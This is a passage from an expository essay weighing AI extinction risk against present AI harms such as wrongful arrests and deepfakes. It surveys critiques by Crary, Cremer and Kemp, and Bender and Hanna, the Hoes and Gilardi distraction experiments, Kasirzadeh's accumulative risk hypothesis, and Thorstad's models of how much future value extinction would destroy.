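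Some people find comfort in the idea of machine successors. *Why They Disagree* (2025) collects arguments from debates about AI risk, including claims that machines could carry life from Earth and humanity's legacy into space even if biological humans died, and that AI could leave human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule. On the total view, the time capsule would have no value unless it made somebody's life better.

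The possibility of AI successors is a problem for people who think only extinction has predictable effects on the far future. MacAskill points out that an AI takeover would change who controlled the future, not whether there was a civilisation. They can think a takeover would ruin the far future only if they judge that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to make that judgment while refusing to judge whether a world dominated by the United States would be better or worse than one dominated by China.

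One possible answer is that any two human societies have far more in common with each other than either has with an AI. That would justify more confidence that a takeover would be bad, but MacAskill thinks human-led futures could also differ greatly in value.

Other successors might appear after a disaster that killed all humans but left no AI behind. MacAskill guesses that if most other mammals survived, another species would have a better than even chance of eventually building a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Together these guesses give roughly a 75% chance of a replacement. If the replacement would be as good as humanity on average, preventing human extinction would protect only about a quarter as much future value as it would if no replacement were possible. An AI that killed everyone and then spread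 through space could prevent those other civilisations from arising or settling here, which would make its values matter even more.

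## The view that present AI harms should not rank below extinction

MacAskill and Assadi want people to pay more attention to outcomes other than extinction, but they still judge each outcome by its effect on the whole future. Many researchers in AI ethics, which studies how AI systems affect people's rights, work and safety, object to judging harms that way. Imagining the Digital Future's essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) plainly states the view they oppose, arguing that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct".

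The critics make four claims, and a person can accept one without the others:

- If the future might contain enough people, any injury today becomes negligible by comparison.
- The people who decide how much the future counts are few, and they are unlike most of humanity.
- Harms that are already happening have a claim on us that speculative harms lack.
- Talk of extinction serves AI companies by drawing attention away from the damage they do now.

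### How a huge future makes present injuries negligible

The philosopher Alice Crary writes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that longtermists let the number of future people "drown out current moral problems". The arithmetic supports her. Suppose a government can either prevent the 1,000 deaths from faulty medical advice or spend the same money on reducing the risk of extinction. The table shows how large a reduction would be worth as much as saving the 1,000 lives.

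| People counted | Equivalent cut in the probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| The 8 billion now alive | 1 in 8 million |
| Sagan's 500 trillion future people | 1 in 500 billion |
| 10⁵⁸ simulated people | 1 in 10⁵⁵ |

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) reports the last of these population figures, which assumes that civilisation spreads far beyond our group of galaxies. Bender and Hanna (2026) treat the figure as a joke in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, an episode of their podcast.

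Crary's main example is climate change. Ord and MacAskill consider whether global heating could cause extinction, and they rank it below AI and engineered diseases because they think those are more likely to cause it. She objects that this makes the people climate change is already killing or displacing seem relatively unimportant.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines longtermism by its strong version, in which reducing the probability of extinction matters more than building a hospital. Weaker versions treat the far future as one priority among several, but Crary says her argument applies to them too.

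The science writer Adam Becker complains that once people call a threat existential, no lesser threat can outweigh it. A commenter on *More Everything Forever*, a forum post about Becker's 2025 book of the same name, replied that a lesser disaster also reduces humanity's chance of reaching a good future, so it can be counted as a fraction of an extinction based on the size of that reduction. The commenter thinks a disaster that set civilisation back would count as at least a tenth of an extinction. Such a disaster would then matter at least as much as extinction if it were ten times as likely.

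This reply works for extreme climate change but not for one person's injury, which barely affects humanity's prospects. A defender of the ranking can say that putting extinction first does not mean neglecting everything else, and most people who rank it first also want working hospitals and courts. But if future lives count in full, expected loss alone gives them little reason to pay for hospitals or courts. They need another principle, such as a duty to particular people or a limit on how much present people owe future generations. Shulman and Thornley apply such a limit when they let citizens decide how much to pay for the sake of later generations.

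### Who decides how much the future counts

Anyone who calculates an expected loss from extinction has to choose a number for how bad extinction would be. Cremer and Kemp argue that a small and unusual group has made that choice. They use the term "techno-utopian approach" for the ideas on which Bostrom and others founded the study of existential risk. The approach combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism, which holds that there is value in exploring ways of living beyond present human biology.

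All three seem to be minority views. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. Most researchers on existential risk work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires and millionaires provide a disproportionate share of their funding. Crary adds that tax exemptions for wealthy charities use up public money that voters could otherwise have controlled.

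Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct, but they worry that a few people could commit everyone else to risks that most would refuse. They also point out that under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of sustainable and equal life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. However, they think most people would probably agree on avoiding extinction itself. Their objection is therefore stronger against the wider category of existential catastrophe, and against very large estimates of the lost future, than against the claim that extinction would be terrible.

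Crary gives an example of how ranking by long-run effects can disadvantage poor people. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country was substantially more important for humanity's future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries were generally more innovative and productive. He later added a note saying that lives in rich countries are not intrinsically more valuable and that public health programmes should generally favour worse-off countries. But anyone who judges actions only by their effect on the far future must still compare living people by how useful they are to that future.

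DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises a historical argument by Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. TESCREAL is their acronym for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, longtermism and effective altruism. They trace the values behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that the same discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build it and lead to systems that harm marginalised groups. This history is a good reason to check whose injuries a ranking of AI harms leaves out, although an idea's origin cannot show that it is false, and someone can fear extinction without sharing any of these beliefs.

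### Whether harms already happening have a stronger claim

Co-liberative Computing, a website that summarises Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, says that talk of extinction obscures harms such as wrongful arrests from facial recognition and abuse using deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts non-consensual AI-made intimate imagery among the well-documented harms.

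Responsibility is a better reason than certainty to put present harms first, because expected loss already takes certainty into account. If police jail a man because a facial recognition system mistook him for someone else, they owe him his release and some compensation, however large other dangers are. Having spent the money on preventing extinction would not excuse them from paying him.

In a related argument, Crary says longtermists try to measure well-being from no particular point of view, and so miss injustices that people can understand only by knowing the history behind them. For example, if most people arrested by mistake belong to a group that police have long mistreated, counting the days each person spent in jail leaves out part of the injustice.

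She therefore also rejects the philosopher Peter Singer's compromise, which is to emphasize extinction less and present poverty more. Singer argues that educating people and helping them escape poverty is as likely as almost anything else to improve the long-term future, and would be good even if it did not.

These arguments show that some duties do not depend on the size of the harm, but they don't determine how a government should divide the money it has left after meeting those duties.

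Extinction would also kill the people AI already harms most. If the risk is 5%, the man in jail faces it too and has a strong interest in preventing it. Bender said on the podcast that artificial superintelligence is never going to happen, so she would reject that figure. Much of the dispute is therefore about how likely extinction is, rather than whose lives matter.

AI progress has made that position harder to defend. In the same episode, Hanna dismisses a claim by the AI researcher David Krueger that leading companies use AI to write almost all their code. Leading AI companies have publicly said that AI writes a large share of their code. These statements support Krueger's view that AI development is changing quickly, though they do not show that a superintelligence would kill anyone.

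Cremer and Kemp have a more careful objection to speculative risks. Researchers know much more about climate change than about future AI, so a complete story in which AI kills everyone is easier to imagine and harder to rule out than one in which climate change does. A risk can therefore rank higher because less is known about it. This is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities of extinction from AI, but not to wait for proof before acting, because if the proof were extinction itself, nobody would be left to act.

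### Harms that are permanent for their victims

Some present AI harms are at least partly permanent, even though society carries on. A man whom police jail by mistake may receive compensation, but he cannot get the time back. Even if a woman persuades a website to delete a sexual deepfake of her, she cannot know how many strangers kept a copy.

Cultural losses can be permanent too. Suppose AI systems work much better in a few dominant languages, and parents in a small community stop teaching their children the community's language. After the last fluent speaker dies, recordings may preserve some of the language but not everything its speakers knew. A language is also unique in the sense Sunstein applies to a species of tiger.

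Discrimination can do permanent harm to its victims even if society later ends it. If biased hiring software keeps someone out of work for 20 years, a later reform will not restore the career that person lost.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, notes that people usually distinguish existential risks from social risks by how widely the harm spreads and whether civilisation could recover. A victim's loss can be permanent even if civilisation recovers, so permanence alone cannot justify ranking extinction above present AI harms. The ranking must depend on the number of victims or the loss of the future.

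If the case for ranking extinction first rests on the number of people now alive, even someone who holds an equivalence view can accept it, but only if extinction is likely enough. Counting the lost future can keep extinction first even at very low probabilities, but only by relying on the large numbers that Crary, as well as Cremer and Kemp, object to.

### Whether extinction warnings serve AI companies

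An AI company that warns of extinction also implies that its products are extraordinarily powerful. Bender calls such warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026) and thinks they draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. In the Taipei Times (2023), Torres accepted that some people sincerely fear extinction but said that profit motivated much of the debate.

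According to a 2025 net.wars review of Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, the two regard people who predict doom and people who promise utopia as fundamentally alike, because both ignore present harms. Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher and guest on Bender and Hanna's podcast, objects that extinction warnings hold a future machine responsible instead of the people who build and profit from it.

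In another complaint from the book, quoted in Eye magazine, Bender and Hanna say they would expect people "ostensibly concerned with the future of humanity" to campaign for lower carbon emissions, but instead see a rush to build larger models that use more energy. This is a fair criticism of companies that warn about AI while racing to build it, but not of campaigners who want the race to stop.

Many of those campaigners ask for policies that would hurt the companies. The Imagining the Digital Future essay calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. The podcast episode criticises a panel hosted by US senator Bernie Sanders, who complained that nobody had paused AI development. A company might benefit from vague fears about its products, but not from a ban. A danger may also be real even if a company exaggerates it for profit.

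It is also unclear how much official attention extinction has taken from other subjects. Bender and Hanna regret that one of the nine AI forums organised by Senator Chuck Schumer dealt entirely with existential risk, but that left eight for other subjects.

### Testing whether extinction warnings distract people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether people worry less about present harms after reading about extinction. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

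One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI catastrophes. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

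The catastrophe headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows their effect on ratings of present harms. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance, corrected for the many tests the researchers ran. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

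| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

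If the headlines distracted people, these effects should be negative. Only one is, but it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from that experiment's uncorrected P value suggests a true effect on perceived impact between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. Participants in every group of that experiment also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

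The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this research that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, given the one negative result. Hoes more cautiously told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

The main results also do not measure effects on funding or legislation. Participants could rate both kinds of harm highly, but a foundation that spends a dollar on one cannot spend it on the other. Participants also read a few headlines only once, and years of news coverage may have a different effect. Even if the public remains worried about bias and job losses, politicians and donors may shift their attention to extinction. To test that, researchers would need to track grants, hearings and laws as extinction warnings became more common.

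Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not kept the public mobilised for long, and that people become more concerned when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, people who fear extinction might win more support by talking about present harms.

Some safeguards help with both present harms and extinction risk. Kasirzadeh cites interpretability research, which studies how AI systems reach their results. Researchers have used it to look for unfair decisions, and they now hope to use it to find dangerous behaviour in advanced systems. Independent testing and a legal power to withdraw a faulty system could also serve both purposes. Other measures address only one kind of harm, so they compete for money. A filter that blocks sexual deepfakes would not stop an AI takeover, and protecting a model from theft would not help someone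 the police had wrongly arrested.

### How smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe

Present harms might themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh thinks researchers have neglected this possibility because they usually imagine a sudden disaster. Ord, for instance, describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. In a 2023 interview, Hinton said Gebru's concerns about AI were not "existentially serious" in the way his own were.

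Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. An imagined crisis in 2040 shows how this might happen:

1. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and constant surveillance has weakened trust in government.
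2. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents.
3. Financial markets, which AI manipulation had already made unstable, collapse. Hospitals and communications begin to fail.
4. People no longer know which information to trust, so governments struggle to restore order or work together.
5. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

A simple calculation (not Kasirzadeh's) shows why ranking harms one at a time could miss this danger. Suppose society has five protections, such as reliable news and a secure power grid, and collapses only if all five fail in the same crisis. If each has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of collapse is 1 in 100,000. If AI raises one protection's chance of failure to 50%, the chance of collapse rises to 5 in 100,000. If AI raises all five to 50%, the chance of collapse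 is about 3%, and restoring one of them to 10% lowers it to about 0.6%. The same repair therefore reduces the chance of collapse by hundreds of times as much when the other four protections are also weakened.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that countries now depend on each other much more, and that Covid-19 quickly disrupted global economies and supply chains. Interdependence explains how a collapse could spread, but not why survivors would never rebuild. Rodriguez's research gives some reason to expect they would, unless the wars or the AI systems continued to threaten them. Kasirzadeh's argument better supports a temporary global catastrophe, which is all that a weaker version of the hypothesis claims.

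Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider gradual accumulation less plausible than a sudden takeover, but does not estimate the probability of either. Kasirzadeh proposes computer simulations to study how the harms interact. The two dangers would also need different oversight. International controls on the most advanced AI could help prevent a takeover, while accumulating harms would require regulators in many sectors to share information, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

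Cremer and Kemp similarly call the line between existential and other global catastrophes "hazy and arbitrary". They would judge an event by how much it adds to the overall likelihood of extinction, not by whether it could kill everyone by itself. Even a strict follower of maxipok could then have a reason to fight disinformation or repair a vulnerable power grid.

Widespread loss of trust in the courts might also make extinction more likely, but a single wrongful arrest would have almost no effect on that risk. Crary sees the injustice to the person in jail as a reason to act, whatever its effect on humanity's chances of survival.

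## How much future value extinction would destroy

How far extinction outranks other AI harms depends mostly on how many good lives would follow if humanity survived. Crary, Cremer and Kemp object to setting today's priorities by the huge number of people who might live in the future, but none of them shows that the number would be small. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that it might be small, without questioning the total view or the method of expected loss.

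### The case that the future is vast

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of today's most important decisions. They estimate the number of future people by multiplying how many centuries humanity might last by how many people might live in each. They take their scenarios from Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*. Three of these leave out digital minds:

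| Where people live | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10,000 | 10 billion | 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) |
| The solar system | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| The Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |

The first row assumes that humanity lasts about a million years, roughly as long as other mammal species. Even at a small probability, the larger scenarios can account for most of the expected number of future people. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years would multiply the figure in the first row by 100.

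Greaves and MacAskill therefore think that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴ lives. Since this relies on small chances of space settlement or digital minds, they also test lower estimates of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reaches 10¹⁴ without space settlement or digital minds. It assumes only a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with ten billion lives per century.

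They then compare ways of spending $100. Spending it on bed nets that protect people from malaria saves about 0.025 lives. The table gives their estimates of how many future lives the same $100 would add in expectation if spent on reducing existential risk.

| Use of $100 | If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives | 10¹⁸ lives | 10²⁴ lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
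| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the most cautious estimate, AI safety is the only option that beats bed nets, by a factor of 4,000, but it also has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion would prevent one in every hundred such catastrophes. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for this kind of estimate.

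Even the cautious estimate depends on humanity being fairly safe. If the risk of extinction were constant, humanity could expect to survive another 10,000 centuries only at a risk of about 0.01% per century. Many who rank extinction first think the risk this century is hundreds of times higher.

### What the future is worth if the danger never falls

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad asks what happens if the risk is high and stays high. Suppose that every century of human life is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. (In the calculation about Parfit's two wars, r stood for the chance of recovery.) People survive this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then

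(1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + (1 − r)³v + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4v. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly 1,000v.

Now suppose that a safety measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, but has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival secures this century's value, v, plus the expected value of everything afterwards, v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The gain is therefore

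fr × v/r = fv.

A 10% cut in extinction risk has the same value whether the risk is high or low. When the risk is higher, the cut removes more danger, but the future it protects is shorter by the same proportion.

Suppose r is 20% and f is 10% (these are not Thorstad's numbers). The measure then lowers the risk from 20% to 18%. Surviving the century is worth 5v, so this two-point reduction is worth 0.1v, or a billion lives if a century contains 10 billion. The same reduction would be worth 2 trillion lives if the future were certain to contain 10¹⁴.

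Removing this century's risk entirely would gain exactly v, so in this model the expected loss from extinction this century is one century's worth of value, whether the risk is 20% or 0.01%. That loss is still enormous, but it is far smaller than the figures in Greaves and MacAskill's table.

The case for delaying AI also weakens. If extinction would destroy 5v, cutting its risk by one percentage point is worth about five years of human life at its present value. Barnett would then be right to refuse a ten-year delay in exchange for that reduction, even if future people counted in full.

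Thorstad also considers whether later centuries might be worth more than this one. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, the 10% cut is worth 0.5v. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5v. If it grows with the cube, as it might if people settled space in every direction, the cut is worth 60.5v. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by 10% in every future century would gain only about 0.56v.

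In *#18 David Thorstad*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad says he doubts that existential risk is very high. If he is right, his model implies that humanity's future would be longer and that extinction would destroy more value. But cutting the risk by a tenth would still gain only 0.1v, because there would be less risk to cut.

### The time of perils

The result changes if the danger is temporary. The time of perils hypothesis holds that extinction risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, surviving this century is worth 10,000v instead of 5v, and the same two-point cut gains 200v.

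The next table gives the value of that cut for dangerous periods of different lengths. The first row is an addition to Thorstad's results.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
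| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |

The stakes are very high only if the risk of extinction soon falls to almost zero and stays there. If the risk remains at 20% per century for 20 centuries, humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving that period, so making the first century safer achieves little.

Supporters give several reasons to expect such a fall. Shulman, quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, thinks the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries. In his view, cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, local production could help economies recover from disruption, and space colonies could survive a disaster on Earth. Sagan and Ord hope that people will become wise enough to handle their inventions. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should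 spend more on safety.

Thorstad finds these reasons inadequate. If new technology has made this century dangerous, even more powerful technology could make later centuries worse. He also thinks Sagan and Ord say too little about how wisdom would reduce risk so steeply. Uniting the world's governments, for example, would give leaders a reason to protect everyone instead of only their own citizens. But some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unity would make preventing extinction at most 20 times as important to their leaders, while the risk would have to fall by a factor of 2,000 to go from 20% to 0.01%.

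Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's argument one of the best, but objects that consumption causes the danger in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas most people who fear extinction blame technology. The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, though each country would prefer to leave the expense to others. Some safety technology is itself dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it.

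Space colonies would mainly protect people from natural disasters. Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes at one in 10,000 this century and the total existential risk at one in six. A hostile superintelligence that had conquered the Earth would be unlikely to leave a colony on Mars alone. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, but building them would take many millennia.

These objections weaken the case that the risk will fall quickly, but they don't show that it will stay constant. The assumption of constant risk has a large effect, because even a gradual fall can greatly lengthen humanity's expected future if it continues. Suppose, as an invented example, that the risk is 20% this century, 10% in the next, 6.7% in the third, and so on, always 20% divided by the number of the century. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, humanity can expect to last about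 430,000 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains over 10,000v.

Commenters on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* disagree about how existential risk is likely to change over time. One points out that the risk must have been low for most of human history, since humanity is still here, so a temporary rise is no stranger than a permanent one. Another replies that the risk could rise and fall repeatedly, and that a short period of danger followed by near-perfect safety is only one of many possible patterns. They agree that the answer depends on technology, and that historical averages are of little help in predicting its effects.

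### Whether well-aligned AI would end the danger

Many people who worry about AI also think it could end the time of perils. A superintelligence that shared human goals could block hostile AI systems, detect new diseases and enforce treaties indefinitely. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that delaying such a system could therefore increase the danger from other technologies, and that delay tends to lower total risk only if AI accounts for a large enough share of it.

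Thorstad leaves this argument aside because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. *Charting the precipice*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, sets it out in four claims: the risk is high now and people can reduce it; aligned AI would make it very low and keep it there; the resulting future would be long and good; and that future has overwhelming moral weight. Rethink Priorities breaks these claims into 18 premises and thinks that a low credence in the whole argument is reasonable, and that people who rely on it alone may have to act on a probability below 1%.

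Counting premises can make an argument look weaker than it is. Rethink Priorities assigns no probabilities to the 18 premises and says that some may be unnecessary. Several are also likely to be true or false together. For instance, an AI system that could prevent engineered pandemics could probably help prevent other disasters. The first five premises concern whether AI is an existential threat. If those were false and the total risk were low, humanity's future would probably be longer, and extinction would be a greater loss.

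Even a small chance that the risk will fall later can make the two-point cut much more valuable. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever, the cut is worth about 20v. If the chance of that fall is 1%, the cut is worth about 2.1v, which is still 21 times what it is worth if the risk is certain to stay at 20%.

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) uses similar reasoning against Thorstad, supposing a 10% chance that near-perfect safety is possible and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after escaping the present danger. Together, these doubts reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of only 100. A commenter replies that the case for preventing extinction then needs the extra assumption that one powerful technology can remove the danger from all the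 others, which many donors will not accept. The assumption is controversial, but no one knows enough about future AI to justify giving it less than a 1% chance.

### Mistakes in published estimates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, identifies three errors that make published estimates too high.

The first mistake is to confuse the total risk over a long period with the risk in one century. When Bostrom multiplied 10¹⁶ future lives by one chance in 100 million, he treated a small cut in risk as an equal chance of surviving the whole billion years. But if the danger is constant, even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of at most about two in a million per century. People alive today can reduce this century's risk, but they have little control over the risk ten million centuries from now.

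The second is to ignore background risk, meaning the dangers that a safety measure leaves in place. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In one version of their model, each year of life costs $18 to $50, less than the roughly $100 that Thorstad gives for the best global health programmes. They assumed that nothing else would end humanity for a million years and that the reduction would last throughout. Thorstad corrects the estimate by assuming a total risk of 20% per century and a reduction only in this century, which raises the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000 per year of life.

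The third error is to assume that people will fill whatever space is available. Demographers expect the population to shrink after about 2100, and the low projection by Spears and Geruso implies 20 to 30 billion future lives even without a catastrophe. Thorstad applies the same criticism to a model in which people spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light. If settlers take 1,000 years to fill each planet before moving on, preventing extinction remains the better use of money only if the risk per century is about nine times lower.

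The first two corrections assume that the danger stays high, so they matter little if the time of perils ends soon. The third does not need that assumption, but it projects current family sizes across thousands of years. Thorstad adds that digital minds designed to expand could fill space much more readily than humans would, so the number of future lives depends heavily on whether such minds are possible.

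### Discounting later lives

Discounting greatly shortens the delay that Bostrom's argument can justify, and it also shrinks the benefit of reducing risk. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the whole future is worth only about as much as one undiscounted century, so the 200v gain from the time of perils falls to 0.02v. Even at 0.1% a year, the gain is only 0.2v.

Pure time preference, which discounts well-being just because it comes later, is hard to defend. At a rate of 1% a year, one death today would matter as much as about 23,000 deaths 1,000 years from now. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley reject it in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, as does Ord. Thorstad notes that a few philosophers have recently defended it or something close to it.

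Discounting because the future may never arrive is much easier to justify. A constant extinction risk of 20% per century has the same effect as a discount rate of about 0.22% a year. As Thorstad notes, critics of longtermism who expect the danger to persist may therefore not need pure time preference. But this discount rate should fall when the danger does, so it gives no independent reason to doubt the value of the future after the time of perils.

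### Tiny chances of enormous value

Some estimates rely on very unlikely futures. Bentham's Bulldog supposes a 0.01% chance of 10⁵² happy future people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then add 10²⁸ lives in expectation, far more than saving everyone now alive. Nobody could detect such a small change in risk. Philosophers call the willingness to give up any certain benefit for a minuscule chance of a large enough one "fanaticism", and many think it discredits a theory that requires it.

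One reply is that larger prizes are less likely, so expected value need not keep growing. A commenter on the same post observes that in ordinary life, expected payoffs often fall as promised rewards rise. The blogger answers that the probability would have to fall at least as fast as the prize grew, and that even slight doubt that it does makes the expected value enormous again.

The blogger also thinks there is some chance of creating infinitely many happy minds. The commenter replies that the same chance exists whatever people do, so every option would have infinite expected value. Schell's claim that extinction is an infinite loss has the same problem.

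Forethought notes that an upper limit on how good the future can be would avoid fanaticism, because the value at stake could not keep growing to make up for smaller and smaller probabilities. But the limit may make little difference in practice. If the universe already contains a vast amount of value elsewhere, anything humanity adds is relatively small, and theories with a limit then treat value almost as if it simply added up.

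Extinction can rank far above other harms even if we ignore tiny probabilities. Someone could ignore every possibility with less than a 1% chance and still think there is a 10% chance that the future will contain 10¹⁴ people. That gives an expected 10 trillion future lives, over 1,000 times the number of people now alive. The objection to relying on tiny probabilities is much stronger against a small project that has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, or against estimates such as 10⁵² future lives.

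### Whether the future would be good

All these calculations assume that v is positive. Greaves and MacAskill assume that people will on average have lives well worth living. Rethink Priorities describes a future in which aligned AI protects humanity but political or technical obstacles prevent it from ending the suffering of farmed and wild animals, so the world contains more bad than good.

If bad futures are k times as bad as good futures are good, survival has positive expected value only when the chance of a good future is above k/(k + 1). This threshold is 50% when k is 1, 91% when k is 10, and 99% when k is 100. A larger population does not lower the threshold, because it makes bad futures worse as well as good futures better.

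Bostrom is confident that a spacefaring civilisation could provide good lives, and survival has option value, but both replies are weak if those in power do not care about the victims. Nobody has good evidence about how animals or digital minds would fare over millions of years, so it is hard to justify confidence that the future will be good or that it will be bad.

### Which challenges change the ranking

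Parfit's comparison can test how much each challenge matters. The table uses the earlier formula to calculate how likely survivors must be to rebuild, assuming 10 billion lives per century except where birth rates determine the number.

| Assumption about the future | Expected future lives, after any discounting | Chance of recovery needed for Parfit's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A million years, or a risk that falls to 0.01% after this century | 100 trillion | Just over 50% |
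| Constant risk of 1% per century | 1 trillion | Just over 50% |
| Constant risk of 20% per century | 40 billion | 60% |
| Current trends in birth rates continue | 30 billion | 63% |
| Discounting at 1% a year | 10 billion | 89% |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 3.3 billion | No chance is enough |
| Bad on balance | Negative value | No chance is enough |

Thorstad's corrections reduce the estimated loss by a factor of thousands, but extinction still ranks above near-extinction if survivors would probably rebuild. Refusing to act on tiny probabilities rules out the largest numbers but barely changes the first four rows.

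A high enough discount rate removes extinction's special rank. Even 1% a year may be enough once we count recovery time, which the table assumes is zero. If rebuilding took 100 years and those years had no value, survivors would preserve only 37% of the discounted future, less than the half needed for Parfit's ranking to hold.

If the future would be bad on balance, the total view gives no reason to think that losing it makes extinction worse, but an equivalence theorist's ranking would not change.

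## What people say when asked to compare extinction with other disasters

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about the two wars. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) and found that most people do disagree, although many change their answer when the question emphasises the future.

In the main experiment, 1,251 British participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% or that between 80% and 100%. Anyone who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

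The researchers lowered Parfit's 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. They also left out the cause of the disaster and replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations. In their version, the first step involves four times as many deaths as the second, compared with 99 times as many in Parfit's. This should, if anything, have made it easier to agree with him.

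Participants in the control group read only these three outcomes. Four other groups read different versions:

- The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people.
- It leaves people unable to have children instead of killing them.
- It kills people, but the question adds a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. If anyone survives, humanity could recover and have a long future.
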